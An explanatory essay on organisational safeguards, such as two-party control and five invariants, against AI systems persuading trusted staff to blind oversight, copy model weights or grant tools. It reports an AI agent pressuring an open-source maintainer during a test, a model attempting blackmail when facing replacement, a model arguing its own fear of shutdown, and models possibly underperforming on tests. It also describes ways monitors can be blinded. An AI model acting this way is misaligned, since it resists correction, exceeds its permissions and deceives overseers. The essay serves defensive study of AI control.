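# Organisational rules that limit the damage when an AI system persuades a trusted operator

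## What the rules are and why they assume persuasion can succeed

Organisations that build or run AI systems give some of their staff, called trusted operators, real power over those systems. An engineer can often switch off monitoring, an administrator can copy a model to another machine, and an executive can order either of them to do it. An AI system might persuade a trusted operator to use that power on its behalf, or the operator might do so unasked, out of attachment to the system. Rules about access, approval and record-keeping can limit the damage, but they do not make persuasion less likely to work. The people who write these rules assume that it will eventually work on somebody, and they arrange permissions so that this person cannot cause the harm alone.

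Suppose an engineer looks after the servers on which her company runs a large model. She has worked with it daily for a year and found it very helpful. Over several weeks, their conversations turn to the model's own situation. The model argues that the company plans to replace it, that the monitoring software distorts its work, and that a copy kept somewhere safe would hurt nobody. She tests these arguments as well as she can and comes to believe them. One evening she starts copying the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, to a server outside the company. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. She could instead have switched off the software that records the model's actions, or opened a route from the model to the internet. Her password is genuine and her job permits every command she types, so an alarm designed to detect intruders would not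 go off. She is now a persuaded operator, meaning a trusted operator whom an AI system has led, through argument, deception or attachment, to act for it against the organisation's rules, often in good faith.

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes five scenarios of this kind, including one in which a lead security engineer ends up taking a model's weights out of the company. Eight researchers judged the scenarios, and their median answer was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of the five, although they disagreed widely about which carried the most risk. Eight opinions are not enough to establish a probability. The paper also describes a real attempt in late July 2026, during a test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model set up false accounts and sent emails to press the maintainer of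 an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but human vigilance stopped the attempt. The maintainer was an outsider with no power over the model, so the episode doesn't show how such an attempt would fare inside a company. Experiments on how well AI systems persuade people provide more direct evidence on that question.

### Why screening and detection cannot be the only defence

Specialists in personnel security, which protects an organisation from its own staff, have long dealt with employees who turn against their employer. Paul Martin once headed the British agency that advises on such risks, now the National Protective Security Authority, and Sarah Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) asked what people who worry about AI can learn from this field. An earlier version of their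 article, *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), divides personnel security methods into those used before an organisation trusts someone and those used afterwards, with governance and culture supporting both. Beforehand, the organisation checks the person's identity papers, criminal record and debts, and whether they keep bad company. Afterwards, it watches for unusual behaviour and gives colleagues a confidential way to raise concerns.

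The engineer gets past most of this without trying to. Her company vetted her before she had encountered the model. Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders turn only after they have joined, and practitioners still struggle to find valid predictors of who will. She also shows none of the familiar signs, since nobody is bribing her, no foreign intelligence service runs her and she bears no grudge. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes employees who take up an AI system's cause "entirely in good-faith", for instance because it has convinced them that it has moral claims of its own and that these require a freedom the safety measures deny it. If an interviewer asked such a person whether she meant the company any harm, she would honestly say no, and she might even describe her plan if asked.

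Staff should be trained to recognise flattery, false urgency and blackmail, but a trained operator who meets an argument she finds sound will conclude that the training does not apply to it. Software that scans conversations for manipulation may catch the cruder attempts. However, it must let through much legitimate argument, because companies use AI systems partly for advice, and the persuaded operator may be one of the people able to switch the software off. Screening, training and detection are worth keeping because they reduce the number of persuaded operators, but they do not limit the harm that one operator can do once she has been persuaded.

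The engineer could be right that the monitoring distorts the research, or that the model has interests that count. A rule that demands a second person's agreement applies either way. If her reasons are good, she can put them to the colleagues whose approval she needs, and to the people above them. She loses only the power to act on her conviction alone. The rule has to work when she types the command, and at that moment her employer cannot tell a well-founded conviction from one the AI system manipulated her into holding. Somebody who believes that an AI system is suffering gravely may still think the rule too strict.

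### Human insiders, AI insiders and the persuaded operator

Martin and Mercer define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways", and note that the definition also covers AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They compare human and AI insiders on intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing and access. Like a human insider, an AI may arrive with a harmful tendency or acquire it later, for example after well-meaning developers have repeatedly modified its instructions. It will usually have access to far more data than an employee. It may also accumulate permissions, as long-serving employees do when nobody cancels their old ones, which security people call privilege creep. Persuasion can contribute to this, as in Martin and Mercer's example of a system that claims to its manager that it cannot do its assigned tasks without wider access.

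The persuaded operator fits the scheme badly. Martin and Mercer's intentional insider knows that the act is both illicit and potentially harmful, whereas the engineer knows that it is illicit but thinks it harmless, or even kind. She acts under an outside influence, but it comes from a system that her own company installed. She may not try to conceal anything. She is typical only in that she turned after she joined and already had all the access she needed. The AI system supplies the reasons for the harmful act and the engineer supplies the permissions, so a defence that examines them separately may find nothing wrong with either.

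Some published work on AI risk leaves out the possibility that an AI system will persuade a trusted operator. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists two main threats from models inside a company: models that act harmfully on their own initiative, and human insiders whom the models make more dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a firm called RobotCorp with the National Protective Security Authority's guidance on insiders, and found that the case did not consider the influence an AI system might have over employees. Older definitions of insider risk are broader. The American definition quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) covers a person who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly"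 to do harm, which includes an engineer who does harm in good faith.

### From two signatures to five invariants

Requiring two signatures on a payment is the simplest example of a rule that still works when persuasion succeeds. Suppose a firm's bank releases any sum above £10,000 only after two named people have signed. A fraudster rings the finance clerk and convinces him that a supplier's account details have changed. The clerk signs in good faith, but however gullible he is, he cannot release the money without the second signature.

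The clerk could easily break the arrangement without changing the signature rule itself. He might have the authority to add a new signatory, and add one under a name he controls. He might know the manager's password. He might be able to raise the £10,000 limit, split the payment into two of £9,000, or use a procedure for urgent payments that needs only one signature. The firm therefore needs an invariant, which is a property that holds in every state the system can reach, whatever any one person does. A "state" here means the whole arrangement at a given time, including who has which permissions, which software is running and where the copies of a file are. Write R(p) for the set of all states that person p can bring about alone, by any sequence of actions open to p. The property is an invariant if it holds throughout R(p), for every p in the organisation. Checking R(clerk) would reveal that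 the clerk can make himself a second signatory and then pay £50,000 alone, which a check of today's permissions would miss.

For an organisation that builds or runs AI, five invariants cover the harms that a persuaded operator could do:

1. No one person can disable or blind oversight, that is, the monitoring, logging, review and stop powers through which people watch and limit an AI system.
2. No one person can copy the model weights out of the organisation's control.
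3. No one person can make a tool grant, a decision that gives an AI system a new credential, network route, software tool or permission.
4. No one person can change the rules, accounts or emergency access that enforce invariants 1 to 3.
5. Every attempt, successful or not, leaves a record that its author cannot alter and that someone else reads.

This list is a new formulation of older ideas, not an established standard. Others could reasonably group the rules differently, for example by treating tool grants as part of oversight.

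The first invariant includes the word "blind" because a monitor can run perfectly and still be useless. An operator can raise the alarm threshold until the alarm never sounds, send the logs to a folder that nobody opens, or close alerts as false positives. Levy and colleagues cover the last of these in one of their five scenarios, where a security analyst suppresses important alerts. If a single analyst decides which alerts anyone else sees, the organisation fails the first invariant, however good its software is.

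Weights have their own invariant because their loss is permanent. A company can restart a monitor or withdraw a credential, but it cannot recall a file from a server it does not control, and whoever runs the copy can do so without oversight. By contrast, each tool grant is small, most are sensible, and a busy team makes many of them. The manager in Martin and Mercer's example would probably not have thought he was making a security decision.

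The fourth invariant deals with the clerk who adds a signatory. It also covers emergency access, or break-glass access, which lets people bypass normal approvals in urgent situations. Organisations need it because servers can fail while approvers are asleep. But if one person can open this route on their own word, anyone who can describe a situation as urgent can bypass the other invariants, and a persuaded operator may sincerely believe that the situation is urgent.

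The usual tool for the fifth rule is a tamper-evident log, a record in which people can detect any later deletion or alteration. The log lets other people find out what an operator did, but it will not deter an operator who believes she is doing right and does not mind who knows. An engineer whose first request is refused may try a different approver or a different route the next week, and only someone who reads the refused requests will notice the pattern.

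### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas date back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. Two of them apply here. Separation of privilege, which the paper credits to R. Needham, holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because a single accident, deception or breach of trust is then not enough to open it. From the start, then, the principle covered a keyholder who had been fooled as well as one who had betrayed trust. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access its task needs and, on the stricter modern reading, only for as long as the task lasts. It does not stop an operator who has been persuaded, but it means fewer people have access that an AI system could gain by persuading them.

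The invariants also rely on two ideas from the glossary to Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. A prescript is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Hierarchical control is a scheme in which a further authorisation governs the record of each authorisation, and so on up a tree. The fourth invariant sets a requirement for the top of that tree, because if one administrator controls it alone, every two-person rule below depends on that administrator's judgment.

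Separation of duties, the division of a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone, came into computing from bookkeeping. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney made the case for it in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security policy. They argued that armies care most about secrecy and businesses about preventing anyone from falsifying the books. A well-run firm therefore has different people authorise an order, record the arrival of the goods and approve the payment, so that a false purchase needs several of them to conspire. Their model also required a log that programs could add to but not delete from, which is the origin of the fifth invariant, and barred the person who certifies a procedure from carrying it out, which is the origin of the fourth. In October of the same year, professional and government bodies sponsored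 a three-day meeting in response to the paper. NIST, the American government's standards agency, published an account of it as the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

A rule that divides a task among people is easy to ignore if it exists only on paper. Two-party control enforces the division with a technical check that blocks an action until a second authorised person approves it. If several people are eligible to approve, the number who must do so is called the quorum, such as two of five. Under two-party control, the engineer in the opening scene would still type her command, but the copy would not start. A colleague would first receive a request to approve the transfer of the company's most valuable files to an unknown server.

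### One person may restrict, several must loosen

Any one trusted operator may restrict an AI system, but loosening the restriction takes more than one. Requiring two people for both would be a mistake. An engineer on night duty can pause the model, revoke its credentials or cut its network route on her own judgment, and she needs a second person only to reverse these steps.

One reason is that a needless pause loses some hours of work and the company can reverse it in the morning, whereas a needless release may be impossible to reverse. Another is that if stopping the model took two signatures, each required signer could veto the stop, and a persuaded operator could keep the model running by declining to sign. Requiring two people to stop the model would thus break the first invariant.

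In this principle, "restrict" has to mean reducing what the AI system can do. Switching off a monitor or removing the security team's access to the logs therefore counts as loosening. Destroying the only copy of the weights restricts the system completely, but nobody can undo it, and the same goes for wiping a server that holds evidence. It seems best to let one person do only what others can reverse. Where people depend on something the AI system runs, such as a hospital's scheduling, a sudden stop would itself do harm, so the lone operator should have the power to switch to a prepared fallback instead.

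### What the rules do not promise

These rules limit what one persuaded person can do, but they don't guarantee any limit on what two can do together. The smallest sufficient group for a given harm is the fewest people whose combined permissions are enough to cause it, and the first four invariants require only that this group have at least two members. An organisation can require three, or approvers from different departments, at the expense of more delay, but some number of persuaded people will always be enough. Clark and Wilson accepted the same limitation for fraud, since separation of duty fails when employees collude.

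This limit matters more for persuasion than for theft. A thief who needs an accomplice risks revealing himself to an honest colleague. The persuaded engineer sees no such risk, so she can explain her reasons openly to the second approver, who may find her credible because they have worked together for years. The model may have been talking to him as well. If both of them rely on the same summary written by the model, both approvals can fail for the same reason, which is known in engineering as a common-cause failure.

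The rules also govern only what people can do with the permissions they have. They do not protect against a software flaw that lets someone skip the check, and Martin and Mercer warn that access controls are "never watertight" against a determined insider. An organisation that claims an invariant is claiming that it holds across its actual systems, including any forgotten administrator account or backup server left outside the approval system.

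## Blake Lemoine and LaMDA: an engineer who took a model's side

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, is the best-known employee to have taken an AI system's side against his employer. In autumn 2021, according to IT World Canada's *Google AI engineer put on leave for violating privacy policy*, he began testing whether LaMDA, a Google chatbot system, used hate speech. He asked it questions, some about particular religions, and looked for bias in the answers. Lemoine, who describes himself as a Christian mystic priest, then kept talking to it out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he told the radio network NPR, in Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022).

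On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with LaMDA about whether it was sentient, meaning capable of feelings and experiences. Two days later an unnamed collaborator held five more. They combined the nine into a single interview, rewording some of their prompts and reordering some exchanges but leaving the wording of LaMDA's replies unchanged. *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, the confidential report they wrote from this material, asked colleagues to take the question seriously and did not claim to have settled it.

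In parts of the transcript, Lemoine is still testing LaMDA. He asks whether he might be anthropomorphising, and he points out that LaMDA sometimes describes events that cannot have happened to it, such as being in a classroom. But near the start he tells LaMDA he assumes it wants more people at Google to know it is sentient, and later he tells it that the conversation is meant to convince more engineers that it is a person. Chatbots tend to go along with the premise of a question, so these prompts weaken the transcript as evidence of sentience. LaMDA's replies describe a fear of being turned off, which would be "exactly like death". One reply includes a request for a promise, and Lemoine answers that he will do everything he can to make sure others treat LaMDA well.

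Google rejected Lemoine's claim. He and the company describe the rejection differently, though both accounts may be true. Lemoine told NPR a vice president had laughed at him. In Deccan Herald's *Google sidelines engineer who claims its LaMDA AI is sentient*, a company spokesman said a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him the evidence did not support them.

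Lemoine also says that LaMDA asked him to find it a lawyer. Lodewick (2022) reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* that he insisted he had only made the introduction and that the chatbot had hired the lawyer, but this part of the story rests on his word.

In early June Lemoine gave documents to the office of a US senator, whom he has not identified. He said they showed religious discrimination by Google and its technology, so he was not reporting a sentient machine to the Senate, although the two grievances overlapped. On 11 June, as AI and Faith noted, he wrote that executives were deciding how to treat LaMDA's claims about its soul based on their own religious beliefs.

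The day after he handed over the documents, Google put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. Bloomberg Law's *Google Suspends AI Engineer Who Made Sentient Bot Claims* (2022) places this early in the week of 6 June. He published the interview that Saturday, 11 June, and called this "sharing a discussion that I had with one of my coworkers" in a tweet that appears in SFist's *Google engineer claims AI chatbot has a soul* (2022). Some reports, including Lodewick's, put the publication before the leave, but these dates suggest the leave came first. The leave cut off his access to LaMDA but not to the text he already had.

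Google dismissed Lemoine on 22 July, as Kantrowitz first reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022). The Press Democrat's *Google fires engineer who claims its AI is conscious* quotes a spokesperson as saying that he "chose to persistently violate clear employment and data security policies". By Google's account, it dismissed him for his disclosures rather than his beliefs. When Futurism interviewed him later, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

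### The dispute over his claim

Most of the AI researchers who commented thought he was plainly wrong. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, suggested that this was the one thing they could all agree on. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, compared the illusion to seeing a face in the moon. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that LaMDA rated its possible responses and sent the one with the highest rating. Such a process can produce a moving sentence about loneliness whether or not the system feels lonely.

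Google's spokesman added that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it appeared to be alive. Lemoine replied, according to Live Science, that many of his colleagues "didn't land at opposite conclusions", and he had a co-author. His report described a talk at Google in which the philosopher John Searle called the study of sentience "pre-theoretic", because no formal framework for it exists yet. The lack of a framework is a reason for both sides to be cautious, but it does little to support the claim about LaMDA.

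Lemoine saw himself as acting on conscience. In a post titled "May be fired soon for doing AI ethics work", he connected his case with those of former members of Google's AI ethics group, such as Margaret Mitchell, whom the company had dismissed. Mitchell disagreed with him about LaMDA, saying that such systems mimic how people speak and never develop intent.

### What his access let him do

Lemoine could talk to LaMDA, keep what it wrote and pass it on. Nothing in his report or in these press accounts shows that he could alter the model, copy its weights or connect it to an outside system. He may still have had such permissions, since news stories rarely list them, but the details suggest that his access was narrow. The chat page he used hid which model was answering, and in his report he referred readers to another employee who could find out. He told NPR that he had "never had access to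 those parts of the system" that might reveal what LaMDA was doing when it claimed to meditate. In the transcript, however, he tells LaMDA "I can look into your programming". He may have been speaking loosely of what Google's engineers could do, and even permission to read code is much less than permission to copy weights.

So Lemoine was hardly a trusted operator in the sense used here, and his case does not test two-party control. It does show that conversations with a chatbot far weaker than today's could turn someone whose job was to test it into its advocate. Finding out how often this happens would take controlled experiments. His disclosures broke Google's confidentiality rules but none of the five invariants. Requiring a second signature cannot stop someone from repeating what they have read. It would have been more serious if an administrator of LaMDA's servers had held the same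 conviction. If that administrator had needed one approver and could have picked anyone, the obvious choice would have been the collaborator.

Lemoine also did not hide the conversations from others at Google, so logging them would not have deterred him. In the report he listed the hours at which they should appear in the company's logs and gave anyone with access permission to check them.

### Attachment among customers: GPT-4o

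Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected more people to come to believe as Lemoine did. Asked about this on a podcast in March 2023, he said, "yes, I think you will see more like this" (Fortune, 2023). The best evidence since then comes from customers of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and concerns attachment more than belief in sentience.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described GPT-5 as better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users wanted the old model back. Some had grown attached to its people-pleasing manner, and after they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work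 to the new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it kept to the plan, although business and education customers could use the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's following if it counts people on the free plan, who did not get GPT-4o back. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users building their own versions in the days before the removal. They did not have the weights, so they could only imitate the model or use it through OpenAI's API, which still offered it. An employee with the same attachment and access to the weights could have copied them.

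OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users send messages indicating "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", and that 0.03% of all messages indicate such attachment. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, that its method accepts some false positives, and that the numbers may change significantly as it refines its definitions.

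Even a rate this low could matter in a large organisation. If employees showed signs of attachment as often as users do, and independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 500 employees would show them in a given week would be 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^500, or about 53%. This is only an illustration, because staff are not a random sample of users and few attached people would break a rule for a chatbot. But attachment does exist inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls that model "beloved by many users—both inside and outside Anthropic".

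GPT-4o's users complained, and the people at OpenAI with the authority to decide changed their minds. This could have happened even if every access rule had worked perfectly. Requiring ten signatures instead of two would probably have made no difference, since all ten signatories would have faced the same complaints.

There was nothing improper in this, since companies ought to listen to customers, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model organised it. But in OpenAI's later tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, experts found 42% fewer undesired answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the model it had brought back. OpenAI also credited the users' feedback with shaping GPT-5.1. When ChatGPT became warmer in November 2025, Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that more humanlike behaviour could increase unhealthy attachment.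 A company worried about this kind of pressure could treat the return of a withdrawn model as a new release, and give the safety review to people who are not responsible for subscriber numbers.

### Legitimate channels and their limits

Staff will probably accept access rules more readily if anyone who thinks the company is wronging a model has somewhere to take the complaint. One option is a welfare report, a written assessment of whether a model may have interests and whether the company's treatment harms them. Another is an appeal to someone outside the model's team, who could postpone anything irreversible, such as deleting the weights, until the employee has an answer.

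Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, without committing to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

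Safety was among Anthropic's reasons for the commitment. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, mostly by ethical means, but turned to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. The commitment may also give an engineer like the one described earlier less reason to make her own copy, because the company already keeps a safe one, although Anthropic did not make this argument.

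Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The company kept it available to paying users and granted its request for a place to publish essays. Anthropic's staff read each essay and post it by hand, so the model needed no new credential. An organisation can sometimes meet a model's request, or an employee's request on its behalf, without granting any tool access.

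However, the promise covers storing a model's weights, not keeping the model running, and it does not help an employee who is concerned about monitoring or about suffering now. Anthropic has not committed to treating every retired model as it treated Opus 3, and neither post describes how its own staff could appeal. The stored weights also need guarding for as long as they exist. Retirement interviews and welfare reports can also expose people with influence to manipulative requests from a model. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting of an interview can bias a model's answers. It therefore seems wise to keep the people who hear such requests apart from those who can grant access.

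A hearing also doesn't guarantee that the employee will accept the result. According to a Google statement reproduced in Hot Air's *Google fires engineer who called its AI sentient* (2022), the company discussed LaMDA with Lemoine "for many months", and he went public anyway.

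## Experiments on how well AI systems persuade people

Lemoine, an engineer, became LaMDA's advocate through his conversations with it, but a single case cannot show how persuasive AI systems are in general, or whether a skilled human would do better. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI systems with expert humans. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 members of the public held 18,978 text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supported the work and employs several of the researchers. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

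### Political opinions

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or raise the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The partner was either an AI system or a person, and in both cases was trying to change the participant's mind. The researchers did not tell participants which they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as the number of points by which participants' final agreement exceeded the control group's, after adjusting for their initial ratings.

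The researchers used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and told them to rely on information, the strategy that earlier work had found most effective. They also sought people who could outperform the models. The "selected laypeople" were the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose which policy stances everyone would argue. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

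| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
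| Coached elite debaters | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems therefore moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 8 for the debaters. Forty-three debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with scores attached, and saw what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Estimating the AI's effect separately for each experiment gives it a lead over the debaters of 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after; the last row of the table uses the 4.1 figure. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average.

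The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups this number closely predicted how far opinions moved. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together, so it cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The claims were also not always true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

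The restricted AI still matched some of the world's best debaters after they had trained against it, so a company could not protect its staff just by slowing its models down.

### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. In the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2p over the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.4p. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.8p, so the paper's claim that the AI was "nearly 3x more effective" is less certain than the finding that it did better.

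A later revision of the paper adds a follow-up survey from September 2026 that was not preregistered. It took place about ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the others. By then, the effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. However, Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the change persisted for two months.

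Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, video or in-person meetings. Their participants talked to strangers, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage might not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Inside a company, familiarity could favour either the human or the AI. A respected colleague might talk an engineer out of something a model had talked her into, but she would also be familiar with the model after a year of daily work with it. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which may have hindered people who would normally reuse prepared answers.

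### The attempt on an open-source maintainer

In these experiments researchers told the AI whom to persuade and of what. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that, without any such instruction, tried to get malicious code past an open-source maintainer in July 2026. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which it tests models' hacking skills, and it ran seven models on them 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which included the approach to the maintainer, who refused the code.

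Many of the 19 actions were not attempts to persuade anyone, so the figure of ten runs in 122 does not measure how often AI systems try to persuade people, let alone how often they succeed. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because until then it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

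It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Anthropic has said it will assess the transcripts, and AISI plans an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI declined interviews for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so for now the public account comes mostly from the institute's own documents.

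The agents' activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff then ended every run within an hour. According to AISI, the margin in several cases was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The maintainer had reason to be suspicious because unfamiliar accounts were pushing unfamiliar code. An employee would have less reason to suspect a similar request from an assistant she uses every day.

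### A separate place in the safety case

Dassanayake and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI companies should treat manipulation of their own staff as a separate threat in their safety cases. They reasoned that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, would probably try to manipulate employees, because people are often the easiest way past a security system. It would probably succeed if the company had not prepared for it, since models already persuade people well and many employees talk to them. Success could be catastrophic, for instance if someone copied the model's weights. Because the possible harm is so great, they say, even modest probabilities of an attempt and of its success deserve serious attention.

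The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the first, they cited the finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Those scenarios put the model under unusual pressure, so the figure shows that a model may attempt blackmail, but not how often one would in ordinary work. For the second, they relied largely on studies of the general public, and they conceded that no model had yet been shown to be capable of a sophisticated manipulation attack in the real world.

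The case for separate treatment does not depend on these estimates. Suppose a company claims that its model will not copy its own weights to an outside computer, and proves that the model cannot hack its way through the network. The proof would not cover an employee who copies the weights for the model. In Dassanayake and colleagues' example, the company must therefore show separately that the model will not escape by manipulating someone.

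They say a company can support the second claim by arguing that the model is unable to manipulate its staff, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.

To show that a model is unable to manipulate people, the company would have it try to manipulate volunteers in realistic settings. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a possible standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if every attempt failed, meeting this standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task, because 0.999^4,600 is roughly 0.01. That is expensive but possible. A model that only just met the standard could still be dangerous in a large company. If it made 1,000 independent attempts in a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised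 the test. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues thought that companies could still rely on inability for the models of that time. The newer results on persuasion make this harder to defend, although persuading strangers is only part of what a manipulation attack would need.

The argument from safeguards, also called a control argument, assumes that the model is both able and willing to manipulate people. Two-party control is one such safeguard, and it does not depend on anyone noticing the manipulation.

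The last argument is that the model's good character would keep it from trying. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods for showing good character largely insufficient, since a model may behave well in a test that tempts it to misbehave because it has recognised the test. AISI's July runs weaken the argument further. They show that Mythos 5's training did not reliably keep it from deceiving people when deception seemed useful for a task, though they don't show that it would act against Anthropic's staff.

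### How one safety case left employees out

Even people who think carefully about AI risk can overlook the threat of an AI persuading a trusted operator, as the safety case for the fictional company RobotCorp shows. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026, describes RobotCorp's plan to have an AI agent write software for robots that work beside people. The paper limits the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to 1 in 10,000. It allots half of this allowance to harms that involve human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming, in which the AI covertly pursues its own ends.

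A persuaded operator does not clearly fit any of these categories. She is not malicious, and "mistake" hardly describes an action she intended. The part on scheming covers harmful code the AI writes and harm it does directly to the company's systems, but here a person would give the command. The researchers had a rule for assigning cases with more than one cause, but noted that they had not yet tested it on such cases.

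They recorded the omission as a "surprise" and said that with more time it might have led them to change the safety case. They had considered that the AI might sway a code reviewer, but not that it might sway an administrator. Their design required two people to review each safety-relevant change to the code, barred the engineer who had prompted the AI from reviewing it, and hid the AI's own explanation during the first reading. This was a small team's exercise on an imaginary company, so it cannot show how common such gaps are in real safety cases.

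### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these studies measures how often an AI system could get a trained employee to break a rule. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that nobody had tested scenarios in which a model uses manipulation to disable oversight or exfiltrate its weights. The 2026 experiments measured opinions and small gifts, and the July incident was a failed attempt to persuade an outsider.

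Employees would probably be harder to persuade than the people in the experiments. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about the monarchy, and those who gave money away lost at most £1 that they had just received. An engineer who copies a model's weights risks her job and perhaps prosecution. It is also hard to infer from an average shift of 13 points how many people would take a drastic step, since everybody could have moved slightly or a few could have moved a long way. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Expertise may also make employees harder to persuade, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Finally, a model inside a company would have to begin persuading on its own initiative, in conversations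 that the company may be recording.

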